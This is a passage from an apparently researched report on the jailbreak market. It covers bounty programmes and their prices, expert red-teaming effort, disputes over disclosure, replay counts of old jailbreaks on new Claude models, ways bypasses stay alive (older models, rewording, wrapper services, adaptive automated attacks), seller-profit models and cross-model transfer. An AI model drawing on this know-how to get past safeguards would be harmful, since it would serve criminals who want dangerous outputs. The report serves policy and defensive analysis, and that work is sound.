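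Positive Technologies also has products to sell, and describes its plans for AI in the investor blog post where it presents the study, SecurityLab's *ИИ в кибербезе*. According to the post, the study's roughly 50 authors treated the claims of security vendors and underground sellers with equal scepticism. The finding that the leaked service was a small free model relaying public articles to hackers is easier to believe than most, since a company that wanted to frighten its customers would not choose to publish it.

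Alarming coverage can also help the sellers. More than a hundred outlets wrote about the original 2023 service, according to SOCRadar. The attention led the service to close but also made its name worth taking over.

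## Buyers who want the bypass fixed: bounties and expert testing

Someone who finds a good jailbreak can get paid for it without dealing with criminals. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) that buys flaws in other companies' AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI buy jailbreaks of their own models, but only the kinds that worry them most, and only from people they have accepted in advance.

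### How a sale to 0DIN works

The 0DIN programme launched in June 2024, according to *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026). It accepts flaws in any commonly used model, commercial or open-source, so it can buy a jailbreak of a chatbot even if the chatbot's maker won't.

Under 0DIN's October 2026 terms, a researcher can first send an abstract that names the affected models and describes the flaw only in general terms. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much it might pay. The researcher then decides whether to send the details. This eases the paradox that Arrow described, because the researcher gets an estimate before giving up the secret. But the estimate isn't binding, and 0DIN has discretion over every payment. Anyone who submits a report also gives Mozilla permission to use it.

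0DIN aims to check the details within two weeks, and the researcher must keep them confidential in the meantime. If the two sides then agree on a contract, 0DIN promises to pay within 30 days. A simple sale could take about seven weeks, plus any time spent on the contract.

The researcher also has to show a passport or other government identification. 0DIN won't pay people on US sanctions lists or in sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. It also rejects anyone who works for the model's maker or has exploited the flaw for their own gain. Researchers can stay anonymous to the public but not to 0DIN, which probably deters some people who sell on crime forums.

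0DIN's *Program Scope* gave these prices in June 2026:

| Flaw | Price |
|---|---|
| Extracting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or details of its design | $15,000 |
| Planting false or harmful material in the data a model reads or produces | $5,000 |
| Escaping from the restricted space in which a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Jailbreak | $500–$1,000 |
| Getting a model to reveal its system prompt | $100 |

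The last item is mostly theoretical, since 0DIN marked it as not applicable to any model on its list. A jailbreak might earn more than $1,000, because the October terms let 0DIN grade it as high severity, which pays up to $5,000. But the first ten jailbreaks in 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* all have the lowest grade, which normally pays no more than $500.

0DIN no longer accepts jailbreaks that only get drug recipes out of Claude, and for Grok it excludes copyright violations as well. Since March 2026, it has required jailbreaks to work on at least two kinds of forbidden content. Eddings argues that a jailbreak that works on only one kind probably exploits a quirk of the model's training, which the developer can easily patch, while a broader one points to a deeper weakness.

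To compare jailbreaks, 0DIN uses a formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*)

*V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* how well the jailbreak adapts to different kinds of content, and *F* the quality of the answers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a jailbreak that works on one vendor in five and a tenth of the models, but unblocks everything and gives perfect answers, scores 6.65. One that works on every model but scores only 0.5 for both adaptability and quality gets 7. 0DIN would rank the second slightly higher, even though a criminal who uses a single chatbot would much prefer the first.

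When several people report the same jailbreak, 0DIN pays them according to its severity. For flaws of medium severity or above, everyone who reports within seven days of the first report shares the bounty. For low-severity flaws, the first person gets the full price, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth, as long as nobody has told the vendor or the public. Later reporters get only credit. A low-severity jailbreak priced at $500 could therefore cost 0DIN $850. The extra $350 buys almost no new information, but it gives researchers a reason to report a jailbreak that somebody else may have found first.

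### What 0DIN does with the reports

Once it has a contract with the researcher, 0DIN tries to contact the model's maker with an overview, and the maker can ask for the full report. The maker doesn't have to reply or pay.

If the flaw is in an application built on a model, such as a coding assistant, 0DIN gives the maker up to 120 days to fix it before publishing. Jailbreaks have no such deadline, and 0DIN publishes them when it decides they no longer have much effect on mainstream models. Its disclosures page listed 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones, so about a tenth were public. Some of the hidden jailbreaks presumably still work on some models.

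0DIN sells access to the hidden reports and promises customers "hundreds of days of early access". It also offers a scanner and a threat feed, which it describes as tools for defenders. 0DIN can replay the stored reports on each new model, as it did with Fable 5.

0DIN pays the researcher once and can then charge many customers for the same report, under contracts that are worth enforcing because the customers are ordinary companies. Other sellers of jailbreaks have struggled to do this. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because early access is worth more if publication comes later, and 0DIN decides when to publish. There is no evidence that it has delayed a report for this reason, but an outsider would have trouble telling.

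### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay for

OpenAI's 2023 bounty programme offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but nothing for jailbreaks, according to The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT*. OpenAI (2026) still excluded jailbreaks when it opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. Its examples were a chatbot that uses rude language or returns information easily found with a search engine, and fixing either would do little to prevent harm.

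OpenAI buys more serious jailbreaks through private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary programme on biological weapons into an ongoing one and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. In the temporary programme, a single prompt had to get answers to five biology questions from a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Only the first person to succeed would receive the full $25,000, but OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

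Anthropic's programme has developed in a similar way. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 to invited researchers who could find a universal jailbreak in classifiers it had not yet released. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which also concerns biology, now runs all year and pays up to $35,000. Participants receive a set of harmful questions and free use of a model guarded by the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model. This lets them test without paying for each request or, presumably, risking a ban. Anthropic also asks for reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and public forums, so it uses the bounty partly to monitor jailbreaks that are shared for free.

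Anthropic has a separate channel for jailbreaks that unblock hacking on Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes it as open to everyone but unpaid.

| Programme | What it wants | Listed maximum | Who can submit | When the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks that work on two or more kinds of content | $1,000 | Anyone eligible | When 0DIN does |
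| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Not without OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Nothing | Anyone | At a time coordinated with Anthropic |

### What discovery costs experts

The best-documented bounty is a public challenge that Anthropic held from 3 to 10 February 2025 with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Participants attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. To pass each of eight levels, they had to get it to answer a forbidden question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to do so using several jailbreaks.

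HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks. The two advertised prizes totaled $30,000, so Anthropic evidently paid more than it had to.

HackerOne doesn't give the time spent, but the usual estimate is 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours per participant. Dividing $55,000 by 3,700 gives about $15 an hour.

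The $15 an hour is an average over everyone who took part, and nearly all of them earned nothing. A winner who collected $20,000 after 100 hours of work would have made $200 an hour. The estimate of hours may also be too low. It implies one interaction every 44 seconds, which is fast for someone reading the answers and deciding what to try next. Some participants probably used scripts or prepared their prompts elsewhere, and the estimate may not include that time. The $15 also leaves out what Anthropic spent on running the model, paying HackerOne and having its own staff judge the results. It is best read as the price of getting many people to try, and most of them would have wanted more for the same hours as paid work.

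Anthropic's defences then got harder to beat. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, testers had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on a newer version by January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. Before the release of Fable 5, a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that it produced no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks.

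Even the larger bounties look modest for work this difficult. If another 1,700 hours had produced one universal jailbreak and Anthropic had paid the full $35,000, the testers would have earned an average of about $21 an hour. OpenAI's $50,000 would have come to about $29 an hour. A researcher who expects to be much faster than the other testers may still find the work worthwhile, but someone of average ability has only a small chance of being paid.

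### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The AI Security Institute, a British government team, has had far more success than these crowds. It tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested.

The work had become slower, though. Davies's team took about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards, using an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took them over seven hours. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the difference as a fortyfold increase in expert effort.

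The increase did not apply to everything. On one model, the team needed about five hours to unblock biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The newest models from some companies took about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment by the companies, such as separate classifiers, and much less to the models' growing intelligence. The gap between biological and other requests would explain how a company can truthfully report that its safeguards have held while people on social media are posting jailbreaks of the same chatbot.

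In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, CNAS reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The 1,700-hour and six-hour figures are hard to compare because they come from different tests, the first of Anthropic's safeguards and the second of OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. The institute's testers had also been attacking leading companies' models for years, and the six hours don't include the time they had spent developing their methods. Most bounty participants start with much less experience. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough" measure and says the team is working on better ones.

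CNAS argues that recent automated methods have made jailbreaks easier to find again, so hours of human effort probably overstate what discovery now costs.

The record still stood in May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Fable 5, released the following month, is harder to classify. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in the model's documentation that the institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more independent tasks within days. But Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also said none of the pre-launch testers, including the institute, had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak unblocked too narrow a range of requests to count as universal. In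 that case, the institute still broke the model, but Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.5.

Nothing published since then clearly ends the record, although it may now cover fewer of the leading models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done with an earlier model, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test OpenAI's newest models for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), but it switched off their safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do, so the test couldn't show whether anyone can jailbreak them.

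### The dispute over disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere good to report them. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both would benefit from better terms for researchers, but they also know the current terms unusually well.

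They complain that many developers offer no proper channel. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programmes they have. xAI instead directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

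Google says a reporting programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons and legal complaint forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a particular bad answer but not describe a method of attack, and that they had no assurance anybody would act. They also reject Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

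Each side is partly right. Anthropic trained a classifier against a single reported technique in June, which shows that a developer can act quickly on a good report. The British institute's record suggests that making a model robust against jailbreaks in general will take much longer. Collecting reports is still worthwhile, because a developer can patch individual jailbreaks while it works on the larger problem. 0DIN helps by accepting jailbreaks of Google's, Meta's and xAI's models, though it can't make those companies read the reports.

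The second complaint is secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme can reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the patch would help criminals, but they object to agreements that continue after the patch and may stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty programme, questions why anyone would sign such an agreement for the chance to report a problem, especially when payment isn't certain.

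Anthropic's rules for research on hacking jailbreaks are much closer to what the critics want. Researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement, can publish at a time coordinated with the company and can tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open here because of outside pressure, since the US government had just forced it to take Fable 5 offline over a hacking jailbreak. The biology rules may also be stricter because a leaked biology jailbreak could do irreversible harm, though that would not explain why they have no end date.

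Ordinary software security has different norms. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the wait before disclosing software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may need a longer wait, because a patch by one company leaves the others exposed. But a deadline would still let outsiders check whether a patch worked.

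In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher says he reported two jailbreaks of Claude, which Anthropic marked as resolved. He says he tried one again with the same prompts shortly before the company's stock market flotation in November, and it worked. He also says Anthropic didn't answer his messages. This is one person's account, and a jailbreak can return after an update even if the original patch worked. But he could speak about it publicly, which a participant in the biology programme could not do without permission.

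The last complaint is that developers grade their own work. Anthropic grades biology jailbreaks with an internal rubric and decides for itself how much harmful information is enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have reason to grade low because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. A written record that a company knew about a danger could also help someone who later sues it. However, companies do sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as Anthropic did when it reported the British institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 in its own documentation.

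Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading hacking jailbreaks, developed with other companies, and invited criticism of it. The biology rubric remains private. A detailed public rubric might reveal which information is most dangerous, but the critics ask only for enough detail that an expert could tell whether a submission qualifies, and for a way to appeal to an independent expert.

In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them, inform every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited delay. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's system, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

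### Whether bounties outbid criminals

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without a well-paid legal channel, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Judging whether current bounties prevent this would require knowing what criminals pay for the same jailbreak. There is no reliable public figure, only the forum remark relayed by ZeroFox that bare prompts were cheap.

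If jailbreak prompts really are cheap, 0DIN probably offers more. A seller charging a hypothetical $50 per prompt would need ten to twenty customers to match a bounty of $500 to $1,000. Many people would also prefer money they can declare and spend openly, so a criminal buyer would have to pay extra to attract them.

A jailbreak inside a wrapper service can earn more. The Grok reseller charged $34.99 a month for one of its plans, so 29 subscribers at that price would bring in over $1,000 in the first month. But the owner also has to pay for the model, run the website, find customers and replace the jailbreak after a patch, so comparing a bounty with a year of subscription revenue makes crime look more profitable than it is. It would be fairer to compare the bounty with what the owner of such a service would pay someone else for a working jailbreak, but no such price has come to light.

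Anthropic's $35,000 and OpenAI's $50,000 are much larger, and exceed the $28,000 that Lin and colleagues traced to the best-known criminal brand over three months in 2023, but they are for jailbreaks that unblock biology. Most of the criminal services examined so far advertised help with malware, phishing or fraud. For jailbreaks that unblock hacking, Anthropic's channel pays nothing and OpenAI's public programme doesn't accept them, which leaves 0DIN's $500 to $1,000. The bounties are therefore much higher for biology, where there is little sign of a criminal market, than for hacking, where one plainly exists. That may be a sensible use of the companies' money, since a biological attack could kill far more people than a phishing email. But the companies can't be outbidding ordinary cybercriminals with these large bounties, because those criminals want different jailbreaks.

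FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI warns that these are not market prices, but they help in judging whether searching for a jailbreak would be profitable. Someone who found a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for $20,000 could in principle make a $30,000 profit from OpenAI's bounty. But FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, while OpenAI's earlier test required answers to all five questions from a single prompt, so a jailbreak that met FAR.AI's standard could still earn nothing from OpenAI. Some of the successful attacks on the weaker models used material from public forums, which 0DIN might reject as unoriginal.

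The chance of being paid matters as much as the advertised price. A $50,000 bounty with a 2% chance of success is worth $1,000 on average, before counting the hours spent. Someone who already has a working jailbreak has better odds, but may still not be paid fairly if somebody else reported it first or the company grades it unfairly. On a crime forum, the finder instead risks the buyer taking the jailbreak without paying.

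A dishonest finder could also try to sell the same jailbreak twice, first to a criminal and then to a bounty programme. 0DIN forbids this but would have difficulty detecting a private sale. A criminal buyer knows that the seller could report the jailbreak the next day and get it patched, and has no way to prevent this. A higher bounty increases that risk, so a sensible criminal should offer less. Bounties may therefore lower the price even of jailbreaks that are sold illegally.

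## How long a bypass keeps working: replaying old jailbreaks on new models

A jailbreak's value to a criminal depends partly on how long it will keep working. The best recent evidence comes from 0DIN, which stores the jailbreaks it receives and tries them all on each new model as soon as it comes out. In June 2026 Hall published the counts for three successive Claude models.

| Model | Old jailbreaks that worked | Change from the model before |
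|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 130 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 91 | −30% |
| Fable 5 | At least 11 | −88% |

If 0DIN used the same catalogue each time, and no jailbreak that failed on one model worked on a later one, then 70% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 also worked on Opus 4.8, and only 12% of those that worked on Opus 4.8 also worked on Fable 5.

The 11 surviving jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release and needed no new research. Anyone who already had one could have sold a working jailbreak for the newest model on its first day.

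### Limits of the counts

The Fable 5 run was incomplete because Anthropic suspended access three days after the release. Hall does not say how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tried by then, but the number of working jailbreaks probably still fell steeply. If 0DIN had tried only a quarter of the catalogue, in random order, a full run would have found about 44 working jailbreaks, 52% fewer than on Opus 4.8. The fall would be as small as 30% only if 0DIN had tried about a sixth of the catalogue.

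Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue either. 0DIN's disclosures page has listed 882 reports, public and hidden. If all of them were in the catalogue, about 15% worked on Opus 4.7, 10% on Opus 4.8 and 1% on Fable 5. These shares are rough because some of the 882 may describe other kinds of flaw or have arrived after June. Many of the failures also can't be attributed to patches, because 0DIN buys jailbreaks of every company's models and some may never have worked on Claude.

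It is also unclear when 0DIN made each count. If it tested each model on release day, the catalogue was probably smaller for Opus 4.7 than for Fable 5, and the real improvement was larger than the table suggests. If it counted all three in June, researchers had already had time to find jailbreaks on the two older models and add them to the catalogue, but not on Fable 5, which would make Fable 5 look better than it was. Hall's description of the routine suggests release-day tests, but he doesn't say so for these figures.

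It is also unclear what counted as working in the replay. On one of its disclosure pages, 0DIN scores a jailbreak on each model for five topics: Harry Potter (a test of copyright), anthrax, nerve agents, crystal meth and fentanyl. Hall does not say whether the replay used these scores. If it did, the results are weak evidence about malware and phishing, the uses most criminal services advertise.

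0DIN sells this kind of testing, and Hall's article includes advertisements for its scanner. The headline, which contrasts one famous jailbreak with 11 that 0DIN already had, helps 0DIN's sales. There is less reason to suspect 0DIN of exaggerating the steep fall in the counts, because that result doesn't help it sell anything.

Hall expected the Fable 5 figure to rise once access returned. Anthropic has since restored it, but 0DIN does not appear to have published a second count. Hall's figures cover only Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether other companies' models improved as quickly.

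### Few studies retest old prompts

The replay tests whether a jailbreak still works on a new model, but not how many days it keeps working on any one model, which is what a buyer would most like to know. Hardly anyone seems to have measured that in 2025 or 2026 by repeatedly trying the same prompts on the same chatbot.

Some evidence comes from one-off retests. Futurism describes a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which found that a technique still worked on many of the leading chatbots more than seven months after it was discovered. This shows that a jailbreak can last seven months after people know about it, but not how often one does. Researchers have more reason to write about an old jailbreak that still works than about the many that no longer do.

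The most detailed retest is still the 2023 one by Shen and colleagues, which covered only three versions of GPT-3.5. Their figure of 240 days is how long a single prompt stayed online, not how long it kept working.

A better study would choose a sample of prompts when they first appeared and try each one many times every week on the public version of the chatbot, with the same judge throughout. A prompt that works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing ten times in a row. A researcher who tried it only ten times a week would probably record it as no longer working, and might record it as working again the following week although the provider had changed nothing.

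### What ends a bypass

Five kinds of event can stop a jailbreak from working for a customer, and they leave the seller with different options.

| Event | What stops working | What the seller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Prompts the classifier recognises, on every model it guards | Reword the prompt, or use a model without the classifier |
| Retraining, or a new model | Many jailbreaks at once, including some that nobody reported | Use the old version while the provider still offers it |
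| Changed system prompt | Jailbreaks that the new instructions anticipate | Reword the prompt, or use an API key and write a different system prompt |
| Banned account | One customer's or reseller's access | Use the same prompt on another account |
| Retired model | Everything that depended on that model | Find out whether the prompt works on another model |

Developers can add a classifier faster than they can replace a model, because the classifier runs alongside the existing model. This makes it useful in an emergency, as when Anthropic added one to Fable 5 in June. But a classifier trained on one technique doesn't block others, while a new model can stop dozens of old jailbreaks that nobody specifically targeted. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from 0DIN's counts how much of the fall came from better refusal training and how much from Anthropic's classifiers, which launched with Fable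 5.

Changing the system prompt is easier still, since the provider only has to edit some text, but users can override it.

A ban does not stop the jailbreak from working, so it hurts the owner of a wrapper service much more than someone who sells prompts as text.

Retirement is the only one of the five that a seller can often anticipate, but the three services that ran on the Davinci models still closed.

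### What keeps one alive

Providers usually keep selling older models after releasing a new one, because customers have built products on them. At least 80 of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were not among those that 0DIN found working on Fable 5 (91 − 11). The owner of one of those 80 could keep using it by choosing Opus 4.8, which is less capable but good enough to write a phishing email. A jailbreak can therefore still have buyers after the newest model is patched, unless the provider also protects or withdraws the older ones.

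Rewording can also revive a patched jailbreak, as it did in the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5. This seems to have become harder. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and used a panel of three models to check every apparent success. The two Claude models blocked nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from software that read each reply and used it to write the next attempt.

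If that result holds for other models, a fixed prompt is becoming a poor product. Customers need prompts that keep being adapted, and a prompt pack doesn't provide that unless the seller keeps sending updates. 0DIN's count of 11 would also understate how exposed Fable 5 was, because a replay uses the old prompts unchanged, while a determined attacker would adapt them.

Some bypasses survive because fixing them would damage the product. Willison quotes this argument about prompts that worked on Fable 5, which asked for help defending software. According to the argument, a developer could not remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs. The argument applies more strongly to prompts about hacking than to prompts about nerve agents, since few customers have an innocent need for instructions on making nerve agents.

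Slow handling of reports can add months to the life of a bypass. In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, a researcher complains of 94 days of "non-response" from Anthropic, although the researcher's own evidence includes replies from the reporting platform and HackerOne's dismissal of both reports. Only Anthropic and regulators can check the technical findings, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic neglected a real jailbreak or HackerOne correctly dismissed a weak one.

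### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

A researcher says a supposedly resolved jailbreak still worked on Claude in November, and it may have lasted 20 months. According to a complaint iGuRu.gr published on 5 December 2026, it was one of seven the researcher had described in July. Between them, they had got chatbots to give recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant.

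The Greek article cites and links to an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), so the researcher is almost certainly David Kuszmar. The essay came out on 14 July and can support the first half of the story, but the retest took place four months later, so Kuszmar must have described it elsewhere or added it to the essay afterwards. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly.

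The jailbreak was already known by July. One with the same name appears in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which credits Kuszmar, spelled slightly differently, with reporting it. The centre notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and published its notice on 25 April, listing chatbots from eight companies as affected, including Claude. According to the notice, various companies had made statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it records no statement from Anthropic. It reproduces only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's design.

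If Kuszmar used the same prompts throughout, they worked on Claude in March 2025 and again in November 2026. They may not have worked the whole time, since Anthropic replaced its models several times in those 20 months and a patched jailbreak can return. "Resolved" could mean only that somebody had closed the report. Anthropic's staff might also have tried a jailbreak that rarely works, seen it fail a few times and honestly concluded that the problem was gone.

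Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blacklist would have dealt with the prompts. Blocking a known text is easy, but a blacklist would have stopped very little, because an attacker could change a few words. The more serious criticism is that a company that keeps old jailbreaks can try them all on each new model before release. OpenAI does something like this with jailbreaks from its earlier tests. If Anthropic did it with Kuszmar's prompts, it either missed the problem or decided to accept it.

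The provider may have had a reason to leave the jailbreak unfixed. The CERT Coordination Center described both of the jailbreaks in its notice as low in severity on their own, and a recipe for a petrol bomb is not hard to find elsewhere. A jailbreak that unblocks only this kind of information may last longest, because the provider has more urgent ones to fix, but it would also be worth the least to a criminal.

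### An illustration: sales against lifetime

Selling more copies of a jailbreak can shorten the time it keeps working, as a simple model with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a seller charges $10 for a prompt and sells *n* copies a week. The provider has a 2% chance of patching the prompt in any week even if nobody buys it, for instance because a new model comes out. Each copy sold that week adds 0.1 percentage points, because more use makes the prompt easier to notice. The weekly chance of a patch is then 0.02 + 0.001*n*.

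If something has the same chance of happening every week, the average wait for it is one divided by that chance. The seller's expected revenue is the weekly income multiplied by this average lifetime:

Revenue = 10*n* / (0.02 + 0.001*n*)

| Copies sold per week | Weekly chance of a patch | Average lifetime | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 40 weeks | $2,000 |
| 20 | 4% | 25 weeks | $5,000 |
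| 50 | 7% | 14.3 weeks | $7,143 |
| 200 | 22% | 4.5 weeks | $9,091 |
| 980 | 100% | 1 week | $9,800 |

Selling ten times as many copies, 200 a week instead of 20, raises revenue by only 82%. The total can never pass $10,000, because each copy brings in $10 and uses up a thousandth of the prompt's life. (Above 980 copies a week the chance of a patch would exceed 100%, so the model stops there.)

The assumption that popularity attracts patches is plausible but has little direct support. In the 2023 study, prompts from small families survived OpenAI's November update slightly better than those from large ones, which is consistent with the assumption. Real patches are also rarely as complete as those in the model.

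The model helps to explain why some people keep a jailbreak to themselves. A finder who only wants to use the prompt gains nothing when other people copy it, and each copy brings the patch closer. In the model, a prompt with no copies lasts 50 weeks on average, but one with 200 new copies a week lasts less than five. By this reasoning, the Discord users who asked others not to repost their prompts were acting sensibly.

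Whether a seller chooses a few customers or many depends on the cost of finding the next jailbreak. If the seller replaces each prompt as soon as the provider patches it, the expected weekly profit is the weekly income minus the expected replacement cost, which is the cost of a new jailbreak multiplied by the chance of needing one that week. FAR.AI's estimates suggest that a replacement could cost from less than $300 for Grok 4.5 to about $14,000 for Fable 5.

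| Cost of a replacement | Weekly profit from 200 copies at $10 | Weekly profit from 20 copies at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,934 | $988 |
| $14,000 | −$1,080 | $440 |

Sellers do best by selling a cheaply developed jailbreak to as many people as possible, but an expensive one is profitable only if a small group will pay a high price for it. The resale of jailbroken Grok to the public for $12.99 fits this pattern. The same reasoning suggests that if people are selling good jailbreaks of the best-defended models, they are doing so in private, where security companies are least likely to see them.

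Subscriptions suit customers as well as sellers. Someone who buys the popular $10 prompt can expect it to last 4.5 weeks, so they would need about 11 prompts a year, at a cost of $114, and could be cheated on each purchase. A subscription at $9.50 a month costs the same, and the seller has to find the replacements. The seller may take the money without finding any, but a monthly customer can then cancel.

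A wrapper service hides the prompt, so customers can't pass it on. If customers bought the prompt itself and each gave a copy to one friend, every $10 sale would add twice as much risk, and the most the seller could earn would fall from $10,000 to $5,000.

Faster detection by the provider has the same effect as the friend's copy. If it doubles the risk from each sale to 0.2 percentage points, the seller of 200 copies a week expects to earn $4,762 instead of $9,091. Doubling the background risk from 2% to 4%, perhaps by releasing new models more often, would leave that seller with $8,333. For someone who sells only 20 copies a week, either change cuts expected revenue from $5,000 to $3,333. Watching for heavily used jailbreaks therefore hurts a mass-market seller far more than frequent updates do, but updates are just as effective against a small private seller.

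## Whether one prompt works on many models: the transfer studies

A prompt that works on several companies' chatbots has more possible buyers than one that works on a single chatbot, and it can stay on sale after one company patches it. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of patching a prompt in any week, so the prompt lasts 25 weeks on average. If the prompt works on three companies' chatbots and each company patches independently at that rate, the last patch comes after about 45 weeks on average. Real patches are less independent, because somebody may report the same jailbreak to all three companies.

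The owner of a wrapper service gains even more, since they can switch to another company's model the day a patch comes out, without finding a new jailbreak. Buyers in the legal market also value transfer. 0DIN's scoring formula gives 40% of its weight to the number of vendors and models affected.

One of the sellers ZeroFox saw in June 2026 claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model. The seller may have had one prompt that worked on all of them, or a separate prompt for each model, and would then have had to replace each one when it failed. Research on whether prompts transfer between models gives some idea of which is more likely.

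### How to measure transfer

Researchers take jailbreaks that worked on one model, the source, and try them unchanged on another, the target. The transfer rate is the share that work on the target. In this invented example, model A is the hardest to jailbreak and model C the easiest.

| Source of the jailbreaks | Worked on A | Worked on B | Worked on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 jailbreaks) | 6 (60%) | 5 (50%) | 8 (80%) |
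| B (50 jailbreaks) | 3 (6%) | 35 (70%) | 30 (60%) |
| C (100 jailbreaks) | 0 (0%) | 12 (12%) | 80 (80%) |

Jailbreaks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Half of the jailbreaks from model A work on model B, but only 6% of those from B work on A. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so only 60% of the jailbreaks from A worked a second time on A itself. The 50% rate from A to B is therefore close to the best anyone could expect.

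An overall rate can be misleading because it depends on which models the jailbreaks came from. Nine of the 160 jailbreaks (5.6%) worked on A, but six of those nine came from A. Excluding all jailbreaks from A, the rate is 3 out of 150, or 2%. The overall rate would also be higher if fewer of the jailbreaks had come from C.

Transfer is different from breadth, the range of requests that a jailbreak unblocks, but the literature blurs the two. For example, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls breadth "intra-model transfer" and success on a different model "inter-model transfer".

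### The 2023 claim and the 2024 reply

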